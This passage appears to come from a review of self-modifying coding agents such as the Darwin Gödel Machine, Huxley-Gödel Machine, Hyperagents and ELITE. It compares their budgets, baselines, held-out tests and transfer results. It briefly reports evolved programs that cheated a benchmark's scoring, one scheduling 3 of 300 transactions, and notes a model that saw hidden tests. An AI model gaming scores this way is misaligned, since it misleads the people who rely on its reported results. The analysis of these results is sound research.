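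An equal-spending comparison would give each version the same budget in dollars or tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for), including the spending on diagnosis, failed edits and testing. Each version would need several runs, with a final test on tasks that no search had used. The final test would need about 320 tasks per agent, costing roughly $1,900 per agent at the SWE-bench price, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 11-point gap. Repeating the searches would cost far more. Three runs of each version at $22,000 per run come to $132,000, which probably explains why the original experiments have so few repeats.

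The comparison should also control for how much compute each finished agent uses per task. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent tries several solutions and chooses among them. A suitable control would give the initial, unevolved agent the same number of attempts and the same selection method. Zhang and colleagues' ablations do not include this control.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that matching budgets is practical. They gave their system and an earlier successor to the DGM 200 task evaluations and 24 edits each, and found that steps in both systems used broadly similar numbers of tokens. Agents edit themselves in both systems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of self-reference. The systems differed mainly in the evidence the editor received. In the new system, the editor could also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts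 at the same task. The new system reached 93.2% on a 60-task Polyglot set, compared with 77.9% for the older one. The evidence an editor receives may therefore matter as much as its editing ability, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to few independent runs.

### Loops compared with plain sampling

Even the fixed-editor run builds each agent on earlier ones. A simpler control would be to ask a model 80 separate times for a better version of the initial agent and keep the best one. The DGM experiments did not include this control, so it is unclear how many of the fixed editor's 19 points came from accumulating edits and how many from making many attempts.

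In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran this kind of control for simpler scaffolds that answer questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, and with Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), on which the DGM's fixed-editor run was modeled. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and ADAS was allowed up to 90 evaluations. When the researchers retested the winners ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the sampled one, effectively a tie.

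All the searches also did worse than a scaffold that needs no search, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to small question sets, which made test scores noisy and led the searches to choose scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Retesting the most promising sampled candidates on more questions before choosing one helped more than a more elaborate search did, and let independent sampling find a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

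This result may not carry over to the DGM. A model can write a short scaffold for a mathematics question in one attempt, whereas the DGM's best SWE-bench agent combined six successive changes to a working codebase. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) also found that these simple baselines did worse than evolutionary systems on the three kinds of problem it tested. The paper's own method repeatedly samples edits to the best solution so far, which is close to the DGM's greedy run. That run did worse than the full archive, so the value of keeping weaker candidates probably depends on the problem.

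*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five programming and mathematics tasks. On average, an evolutionary step used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because it has to show the model earlier programs. Comparing methods by the number of programs they produce therefore gives evolution a much larger token budget than independent sampling.

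At equal token cost, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one where evolution did slightly worse. In the other three, evolution did 23% to 28% better. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. The DGM's chain of six useful edits somewhat resembles such a series, but only a run with independent sampling could confirm this.

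Correcting for tokens made less difference than the paper's title might suggest. With programs that cheated the scoring excluded, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% when the budget was measured in programs and 7% when it was measured in tokens. Excluding the cheating programs mattered more in the most extreme case, where evolution had appeared to beat sampling fivefold. The winning program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the lead fell to 2% after the audit. The paper's figures may understate evolution's advantage, because evolution was still improving at the largest comparable budget, while sampling had nearly levelled off.

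*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve? (2026)* gives one reason why evolution may gain so little from its larger budget. About 30% of the lines that evolutionary searches added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the best program. On mathematics problems, tuning the numerical settings of a program taken from partway through a run often matched the run's final result.

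Oved and colleagues' data include one comparison that bears more directly on self-reference. OpenEvolve uses a fixed rule to choose which programs to build on, while EvoX evolves that rule during the search. At equal token cost, EvoX finished between 0% and about 6% ahead on the five tasks. The methods differ in other ways, and neither evolves a coding agent, so this result is only a loose guide to what an equal-spending test of the DGM would find.

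## Other self-modifying agents, 2024 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is one of several systems in which an agent built on a frozen model rewrites its own scaffold. The others follow much the same loop but differ in which code an agent may edit and how the search selects versions to build on. Some researchers ran more than one system with the same model and starting agent, and their results give some idea of how much these differences matter.

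### Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Yin and colleagues, at Peking University and UC Santa Barbara, released Gödel Agent in 2024, about a year after STOP. They wanted it to search the whole space of possible agent designs. Ren and colleagues note in their survey of self-improving agents that Gödel Agent edits itself by monkey patching, which means replacing functions in a running program's memory instead of editing its files and restarting it.

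This is a very direct form of self-reference, and probably a fragile one, because a running program that replaces one of its own functions with a faulty one may lose the ability to repair the damage. When a DGM agent writes a faulty successor, the parent is still in the archive and can try again.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison followed in 2025 with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which can edit its entire Python codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 related works, describes SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent, because the same program solves the tasks and makes the edits. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), SICA tests its newest agent on every task, then has the best agent so far modify itself, with access to the full history of earlier attempts. This selection rule is close to the one in the DGM's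 greedy ablation, which finished about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench.

Wang and colleagues also ran SICA themselves, using GPT-5 to make the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to solve 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose from 40.0% to 50.0%, but the loop got stuck after 360 of the planned 800 task evaluations because its prompts kept exceeding the model's maximum input length. Any agent that can consult its whole history may well have this problem. On Polyglot, with two Qwen3-Coder models, SICA completed its run and rose from 20.3% to 25.4%, a gain of three tasks.

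### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and metaproductivity

The DGM treats a high coding score as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption and built a search method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), that relies on it less. They distinguish an agent's own benchmark score from its metaproductivity, which is its capacity to produce better descendants.

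Their measure uses the biological idea of a clade, which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. (The biologist Julian Huxley wrote about clades in the 1950s.) An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody knows this number while the search is running, so the HGM estimates it from the test results so far:

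$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and all its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and all its descendants}}$$

Suppose that a small archive contains these seven agents, each tested on 20 tasks:

```
Initial agent    8/20
├── A           12/20
│   ├── A1       6/20
│   └── A2       6/20
└── B            8/20
    ├── B1      12/20
    └── B2      13/20
```

Agent A solves 60% of its tasks and agent B solves 40%. Each has two children, so the DGM's formula would make A about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent. But A's children did worse than A, and B's children did better than B. A's clade has passed 24 of 60 tests (40%) and B's has passed 33 of 60 (55%), so the HGM ranks B higher.

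B2 would probably rank ahead of both. It has no descendants yet, so its clade contains only itself and its estimate is its own score, 65%. For a new agent, the HGM also relies only on the coding score. The clade measure starts to differ from that score once the agent has descendants with test results.

For each agent, the HGM draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that centres near the success rate of the agent's clade and narrows as the clade takes more tests. The agent with the highest draw, rather than the highest estimate, becomes the parent. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives little-tested clades a chance. The system also narrows all the curves as the budget runs out. In the example, B's draw would exceed A's about 95% of the time early in the search and 99% of the time once half the budget was gone.

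The DGM tests each new working agent on up to 60 tasks before moving on, whereas the HGM runs one task at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. The HGM adds an agent only when the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents. Testing each agent 60 times would use up the same budget after 13 agents.

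The name comes partly from a theorem by Wang and colleagues. They prove that a search with access to the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every self-modification uses the same amount. Under these assumptions, an agent's true metaproductivity is the expected final result of choosing it, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't guarantee that an average of past test results is a good estimate of metaproductivity. The HGM improves the estimate somewhat by testing high-scoring agents more often, which weights the average towards the best members of each clade.

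### Does a better coder make a better self-improver?

To check the DGM's assumption, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in the finished search trees. They then calculated how strongly that score correlated with the rating each system had given the agent. The weighted correlations count an agent more if its rating came from more tests.

| System | What it rates agents by | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
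|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM | Own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | Clade's success rate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score, while a correlation of 0.778 corresponds to about 60%. Because the clade measure uses descendants' results, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant to keep the comparison fair.

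The clade measure is clearly a better guide to where good agents will appear, though its unweighted advantage on SWE-bench is small. The table may not be good evidence about self-improvement, however. An agent's descendants share most of their code, so the scores of some would predict the scores of others even if every agent in the archive were equally good at editing. The clade measure is also less noisy than an agent's own score because it pools more tests. And the rows appear to come from three different search trees, so they do not compare the two kinds of rating on the same agents.

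I would be cautious about the low correlations for the same reason.

 

A score from 60 or fewer tests is noisy, and noise would weaken the correlation even if coding ability perfectly predicted self-improvement. So the results are better evidence that a search should not rely on one agent's score than that good coders are poor self-improvers. A cleaner test would give several agents the same code to improve and compare the gains.

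In the direct comparison, SICA, the DGM and the HGM all started from a slightly modified version of the DGM's initial agent and had a budget of 800 task evaluations. The starting agent solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA's best agent solved 30 before SICA's loop got stuck, the DGM's solved 32 and the HGM's solved 34. The Polyglot percentages fit 59 tasks, not 60. The starting agent solved 12 of these, SICA's best agent 15, the DGM's 16 and the HGM's 18. The HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks on each benchmark, with a standard error of about five tasks, and these same tasks had guided the searches.

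The saving in computing time is much larger. The HGM used 517 allocated CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with the DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with the DGM's 2,385. Both systems had the same number of tests, so much of the saving probably comes from scheduling. The HGM starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, while the DGM finishes testing one agent before it creates the next. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all their experiments, including those with the DGM and SICA.

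A larger run of the HGM used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 task evaluations. With GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than that of any human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used the same model. The starting agent in this run had only a shell and no file editor.

One HGM agent changed how it edits itself by adding a loop that makes several rounds of modifications per request. Wang and colleagues suggest one can view this agent as "self-motivated". That seems too strong, since loops that retry and refine are common in coding agents, and the DGM's best agents had them too.

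### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

A DGM agent carries out edits, but a fixed procedure written by people decides what to edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure editable too. Their program has a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which does the editing. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but no instructions about which feature to work on.

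The tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed in the main experiments, so even here the agent cannot change everything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the parent-selection rule change only in preliminary experiments.

The four domains were coding, paper review (predicting whether a conference accepted a paper), robot training and grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. In robot training, the search used reward functions for walking forward, and the final test required one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The researchers used mathematics grading only to test whether an ability to improve carries over.

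The unmodified DGM had a median score of 0.0 on both paper review and robot training, because its instructions are about improving coding agents. When the researchers rewrote those instructions by hand for the new tasks, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372, but neither lead over the customised DGM was statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore seem to have done automatically what the DGM needed a person to do.

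To measure the ability to improve, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a given starting point, and then

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{test score of the best agent produced} - \text{test score of the starting agent}$$

The meta agent stays frozen during the k attempts, so it cannot improve. The researchers choose the best agent using separate validation tasks. Unlike the HGM's clade measure, imp@k lets them keep the starting task agent fixed and change only the meta agent, so inherited coding ability cannot explain a difference in results.

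The evolved editors' median gain of 0.620 on mathematics grading was an imp@50. The formatting problem affects how to read that number, and so does the selection of editors. From each of the five runs, the researchers picked an agent whose descendants had improved on it a great deal, giving less weight to gains that came many generations later. A typical agent from those runs might therefore do worse as an editor.

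Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to general record-keeping habits. The evolved agents had written a performance tracker, which logs each generation's score and compares the average of the latest five generations with that of the previous five. They also noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. In another note, they recorded that a later change had overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers.

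Such notes could also help with grading mathematics. But this explanation comes from reading the code, and a run without the memory or the tracker would test it better.

A smaller gain may be more informative. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave an evolved meta agent ProofAutoGrader, a working grader built by people, which had no formatting problem to fix. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the average size of its errors had barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175.

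### Better evidence for the editor, and cheaper judgments

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), introduced by Liu and colleagues in August 2026, keeps the HGM's method of choosing which agent to modify but changes the information given to the editor. Besides examining single failures, the editor can compare attempts. In a "reaction-norm mutation", it compares one agent's attempts across tasks to look for a recurring weakness. A "cross-lineage hybridization" compares attempts by different agents. If one agent succeeded, the other can adapt whatever made the difference, but it has to write its own version because the system does not copy code between agents.

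These comparisons need no extra tests because the attempts are already in the archive. To make useful pairs more common, the system is more likely to test agents on tasks that another agent has failed.

Liu and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of why comparison should help. In the model, a scaffold has many components, and a task fails if any component it needs is faulty. If a failed task needs components 1 to 5, the fault could be in any of the five. If the agent also fails a task that needs components 4 to 7, and a single faulty component caused both failures, it must be component 4 or 5. A random guess then has a one-in-two chance of finding the fault, up from one in five. The model assumes that the failures share a cause, which an editor cannot know in advance. In the simulations, the MGM performed about as well as the HGM when the comparisons gave no better chance of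 finding the fault.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the starting agent solved 41 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The HGM solved 44 and the MGM 47. The difference was larger on Polyglot, where the starting agent solved 30 of 59 tasks, the HGM 46 and the MGM 55. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, the HGM and the MGM each took roughly 95 hours on SWE-bench and a little over 40 on Polyglot.

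The ablations on Polyglot are puzzling. Without comparisons across tasks, the MGM solved 47 tasks, and without comparisons between agents it solved 44. The HGM, which has neither, solved 46. If each kind of comparison helped independently, removing one should have left part of the gain, but it left almost none. Perhaps the two help only together, or perhaps the full system's single run was lucky. Repeated runs would settle this, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few.

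SIFT, which Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada presented in September 2026, uses a language model to compare and rank candidate code changes so that fewer agents need testing during the search. A highly ranked change can still fail to improve the score.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried a selection rule modelled on SIFT's. A model judged seven candidates in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from pairwise results, turned the judgments into a ranking. In a single run, the resulting agent scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository-level tasks, but only 46.0% on Polyglot, where the starting agent had scored 64.0%.

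### ELITE: a search without test scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues' own system, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), goes further and runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each of ten generations, a model reads the current agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. The agent implements each proposal separately, producing seven variants of itself. Automatic checks discard variants that change files they should leave alone, fail to compile or cannot load their tools.

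The agent then combines the surviving variants. It reads a summary of each, chooses up to three to study in full, and writes a new version of the parent that includes the features it considers compatible. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, including short trial runs of the main program, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays. The system keeps a single line of descent rather than an archive.

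In one generation, one variant could report whether a shell command had failed, and another could read very long output without hanging. When the researchers ran a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, only the version combining the two returned all the lines and the failure code. Combining variants can also remove mistakes. In another run, a variant accepted inexact matches so readily that it edited `timeout_ms` when asked to edit a nonexistent setting called `timeout_s`. The combined version still allowed stray spaces but no other inexact matches.

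Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM, using the same starting agent and model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and running each system three times. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent scored 60.0%. ELITE averaged 85.6%, the DGM 86.7% and the HGM 88.3%. The gap between ELITE and the HGM is less than two tasks.

The DGM and the HGM, however, used their results on these same 60 tasks to decide which agents to build on, while ELITE had no access to any results. The final scores of the DGM and the HGM are therefore scores on their own training tasks and are probably somewhat inflated.

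The other two test sets, which none of the searches had used, support this. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 64.0%, the DGM 63.3%, the HGM 65.3% and ELITE 73.3%. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 64.0%, the DGM 62.7%, the HGM 64.7% and ELITE 69.3%. The DGM and the HGM had gained about 27 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing on these two sets.

Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. ELITE could not have fitted its agent to the 60 tasks, but it also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro (25.6 points) than on the other benchmarks (9.3 and 5.3). The starting agent may have had faults that lowered its score more on SWE-bench Pro, so that fixing them helped more there.

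### Why such different rules ended so close together

In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted change raised the score from 36 tasks to 49, and the four later ones added only three more. The initial agent made that first change, so about four fifths of the gain in this run came from an agent that had not yet modified itself.

It also hardly mattered which change came first. When the researchers later tested the seven variants in that generation, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% and the seventh scored 3.3%, so any rule that avoided the broken variant would have achieved most of the available gain. Without ELITE's automatic checks, the average final score was 59.4%, slightly below the search's starting score.

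The other ablations are consistent with this, though most are single runs. With only one variant per generation, and therefore no selection, the final score was still 81.7%. When a model picked one of seven variants without combining them, the score was 83.3%. Picking the variant with the best results on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks gave 91.7%, the highest score of all, but required 210 task evaluations per generation. The resulting agent scored 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent.

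The starting agent was crude. Like the DGM's, it had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. A competent model can find and fix such faults by reading the code, with or without test scores. Three systems that fix the same faults with the same model should therefore end up with similar scores. Any faulty tasks in the benchmark would also limit all three systems in the same way.

Ren, Rong and colleagues also ran ELITE on a better starting agent, using Claude Opus 5.5 with mini-swe-agent, an established human-built scaffold. The first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 73.3%, and after six the score was 83.3%. The total gain was less than half as large as with the crude agent, and it was more gradual. The starting scaffold may not be the only reason, because the model was also different.

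With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the three systems' scores were a little further apart. Starting from 33.3%, ELITE averaged 45.6% over three runs, while single runs of the HGM and the DGM reached 48.3% and 50.0%. Test results may be more useful when the model is worse at judging code by reading it, but the largest gap between the systems is still less than three tasks.

ELITE's clearest advantage is its cost. A run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $8 and used about 80 million tokens, compared with $30 and 2.1 billion tokens for the HGM and $45 and 2.9 billion for the DGM. It was also about nine times faster than the DGM, although this depends on how many jobs each system ran in parallel. The original DGM run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, but it used a far more expensive model and a longer search, with 80 self-modifications rather than about 25.

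### The results side by side

The table lists the results reported for these systems by Wang and colleagues; Zhang, Zhao and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; and Ren, Rong and colleagues. Where two models appear, the larger one made the edits and the smaller one solved the tasks.

| System | Model | Tasks | Start | End | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 50.0% | Stuck after 360 evaluations |
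| DGM | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours |
| HGM | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours |
| SICA | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 30B | 59 Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| DGM | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 30B | 59 Polyglot | 20.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| HGM | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 30B | 59 Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |
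| HGM | GPT-5 mini (solving) | 500 SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8,000 evaluations |
| Hyperagents | As in the DGM's Polyglot run | 50 Polyglot | 14.0% | 34.0% | 80 iterations |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 93 hours on 8 H100s |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours on 8 H100s |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59 Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 44 hours on 8 H100s |
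| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59 Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours on 8 H100s |
| DGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | $45 |
| HGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 88.3% | $30 |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | $8 |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the models, tasks and starting agents differ. The HGM alone appears six times, with final scores from 30.5% to 88.3%. On the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and colleagues' starting agent scored higher than the best agent that Wang and colleagues' search produced. Ranking the systems by their gains would be no better, since gains depend on how crude the starting agent was and how much room its score left for improvement.

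In the comparable rows, which share the same model, tasks and starting score, the HGM has at most a small advantage over the DGM in final score. It finished two tasks ahead in both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and one task ahead in Ren, Rong and colleagues' average with DeepSeek. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, it finished one task behind.

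## Held-out tests and the reliability of the scores

Most of the scores so far come from tasks that also guided the search. An agent can do well on such tasks through ability, luck, or features that happen to suit them. A held-out test uses tasks or models that played no part in the search, which helps to distinguish ability from the other two causes. Zhang and colleagues ran several such tests on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), and its two main runs had very different results.

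### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces an error called selection bias. Suppose 40 agents would each solve 30% of all Polyglot tasks in the long run, and each attempts 50 tasks. Chance typically shifts a score by about 6.5 points, so the highest of the 40 scores will be around 44%. Since all 40 agents are equally good, that score overstates the winner's ability by about 14 points.

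The DGM's Polyglot run shows a milder case. Its best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to choose it, but only 30.7% of the full 225-task benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the measured gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The best agent's score was to be expected to fall on retesting, because choosing the highest scorer favors agents that were lucky on the 50 tasks. The starting agent wasn't chosen for its score, so its luck on those tasks was as likely to be bad as good.

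Even 30.7% probably slightly overstates the best agent's performance on new tasks, because the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. If the best agent solved the same 19 of those again, it solved 50 of the remaining 175, or 28.6%. If the starting agent also repeated its results on the search tasks, it solved 25 of the remaining tasks, or 14.3%. The gain on the remaining tasks would then be about 14 points, roughly 60% of the gain on the search tasks.

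The retest does not show whether the best agent had been lucky or had overfitted to the 50 tasks. Running it on those tasks again would help distinguish the two, since a score near 31% would suggest luck and another near 38% would suggest overfitting. Each run with o3-mini would cost about $5.

Chance probably affects the SWE-bench results less, because the final score covers 200 tasks and only strong agents took the longer test. But there is no corresponding score for the full benchmark of 500 tasks. The 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy, since OpenHands, the human-built comparison, solved 51.0% of them and 53.0% of all 500. However, they come from only three projects, while the original SWE-bench draws on 12, and an agent that evolved mostly on Django might do worse on other projects. At the DGM's prices, testing one agent on the other 300 tasks would cost about $1,750, or 8% of the cost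 of the search.

### Other models, benchmarks and languages

For the transfer tests, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each run and changed the model, the benchmark or both, without evolving the agent further. The table gives all the results, with the two original conditions for comparison. The last column gives the standard error of the gain in percentage points, assuming the two scores are independent.

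| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini (inferred) | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.8 |
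| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (inferred) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The models listed in the two cross-benchmark rows are inferred from the starting scores, which match those of the original runs. If the inference is right, these tests changed both the model and the tasks, which makes them harder to pass.

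The SWE-bench agent did well in every test. Its best result is probably the 28.9% on Polyglot, where the tasks, most of the programming languages and probably the model were new to it. It solved only four fewer tasks there than the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Memorised fixes for Django would not have helped with these exercises, and a lucky score on SWE-bench would not have carried over to them, so this run produced general improvements.

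The Polyglot agent did not transfer nearly as well. With either Claude model, it solved about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent did. The average gain across the two models was about one percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +7. On SWE-bench, it solved nine more of the 200 tasks, a gain of about one standard error that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They say the Polyglot results with the Claude models suggest improvements that "generalize across FMs" (foundation models), and that the cross-benchmark gains reflect "general skill acquisition" rather than overfitting. Gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points support the first claim only very weakly. The second is well supported for the agent from the SWE-bench run but not for the one from the Polyglot run.

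The Polyglot agent may have helped o3-mini and not the other models because o3-mini had trouble with the starting agent's tools or instructions that the Claude models did not have. With the starting agent, o3-mini solved 14.2% of Polyglot, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) solved 32.0%. Evolution raised o3-mini's score to 30.7%, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score. If the explanation is right, the search mostly removed o3-mini's trouble, and the SWE-bench agent would have removed much of it too. This is a guess from the total scores, which could be checked by comparing the logs of the failed tasks.

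On SWE-bench, the starting agent seems to have limited all three models. With it, they scored between 19% and 23%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer Claude model, scored lowest. With the evolved agent, they scored 33.0%, 50.0% and 59.5%. A better model had almost no advantage with the starting agent, so the 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly reflects ability that the starting agent had left unused.

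Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM using only Polyglot's Python tasks. The best agent from this run did slightly better on Python than the agent from the all-language run and somewhat worse on the other languages. It still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider on those languages, even though the search had not used them. The result is useful, but modest because the exercises have much the same form in every language.

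Transfer has been just as uneven in other experiments. An improver that STOP had evolved on one task beat the starting improver on all five new tasks that Zelikman and colleagues tried. When Ren, Rong and colleagues reran the DGM with a different starting agent and model, it gained 27 points on the tasks used during its search but almost nothing on two other test sets. Their own system, ELITE, gained five to nine points on those two sets.

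### The model that saw the hidden tests

During the SWE-bench search, o1's input included the hidden tests, so answers could have leaked into the agents. Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers in the code, and they point out that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models.

The transfer to Polyglot is the stronger evidence that the SWE-bench gains are reliable, since it practically rules out stored answers as their main cause. The argument gives much weaker support to any search whose improvements do not transfer.

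A milder leak is possible even if o1 never passed on an answer. It could have learned from the tests what graders check and where agents typically go wrong, and turned this into general advice. Features based on such advice are legitimate, and they work on tasks whose tests nobody has seen. But the search had better feedback than it would have on real software problems, where no one has already written tests for the correct fix.

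A run in which o1 received only the agent's log and code change would measure how much the tests contributed. The tests may not be essential, since ELITE's search used only automatic checks that the agent's code still worked, without any results from benchmark tasks, and still found changes that raised scores on all three of its test sets.

### A starting agent weaker than published practice

The first DGM agent's editing tool could change a file only by rewriting all of it, so the model could introduce an error in any line it copied. The agent could partly work around this by using the shell, whose description suggested a command for viewing a range of lines.

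Much better tools were already public. Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with a simple prompt, a shell tool and an editing tool. Its engineers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable.

Agent 24's `str_replace` command works the same way as Anthropic's tool, and its two parameters have the same names, `old_str` and `new_str`. The starting agent's shell tool also resembles Anthropic's, with similar notes about escaping text, the lack of internet access and running long commands in the background. The DGM therefore began with something close to Anthropic's design but with a much worse editor, and one of its main discoveries was a better editor that Anthropic's design already included.

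OpenHands, the human-built agent used for comparison, is a lightly extended version of the same published agent. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, compared the two agents and concluded that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message (standing instructions to the model). OpenHands' score of 51.0% is therefore not independent evidence of how far human designers could get with this model.

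By either of two estimates, at least nine tenths of the DGM's gain only brought it up to a level that Anthropic's simple public scaffold had already reached. The DGM's score rose 30 points, from 20.0% to 50.0%, and 29 of those points lie below the 49% published for Anthropic's agent. However, Anthropic used all 500 tasks, while the DGM was tested on 200. If those 200 were as much harder for Anthropic's agent as they were for OpenHands, Anthropic's agent would have scored about 47% on them, and 27 of the 30 points would lie below that level.

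Like Anthropic's agent, the DGM's Agent 24 had a line viewer and string replacement, but it scored only 40.5%, well short of Anthropic's result. Later DGM agents made up the difference with repeated attempts, several candidate solutions and a way of choosing among them, while Anthropic describes a single run that continues until the model decides it has finished or fills its 200,000-token context. The wording of the tool descriptions may explain Agent 24's lower score. Anthropic's engineers put a lot of effort into theirs, testing how a model might misread them and rewriting them to prevent it.

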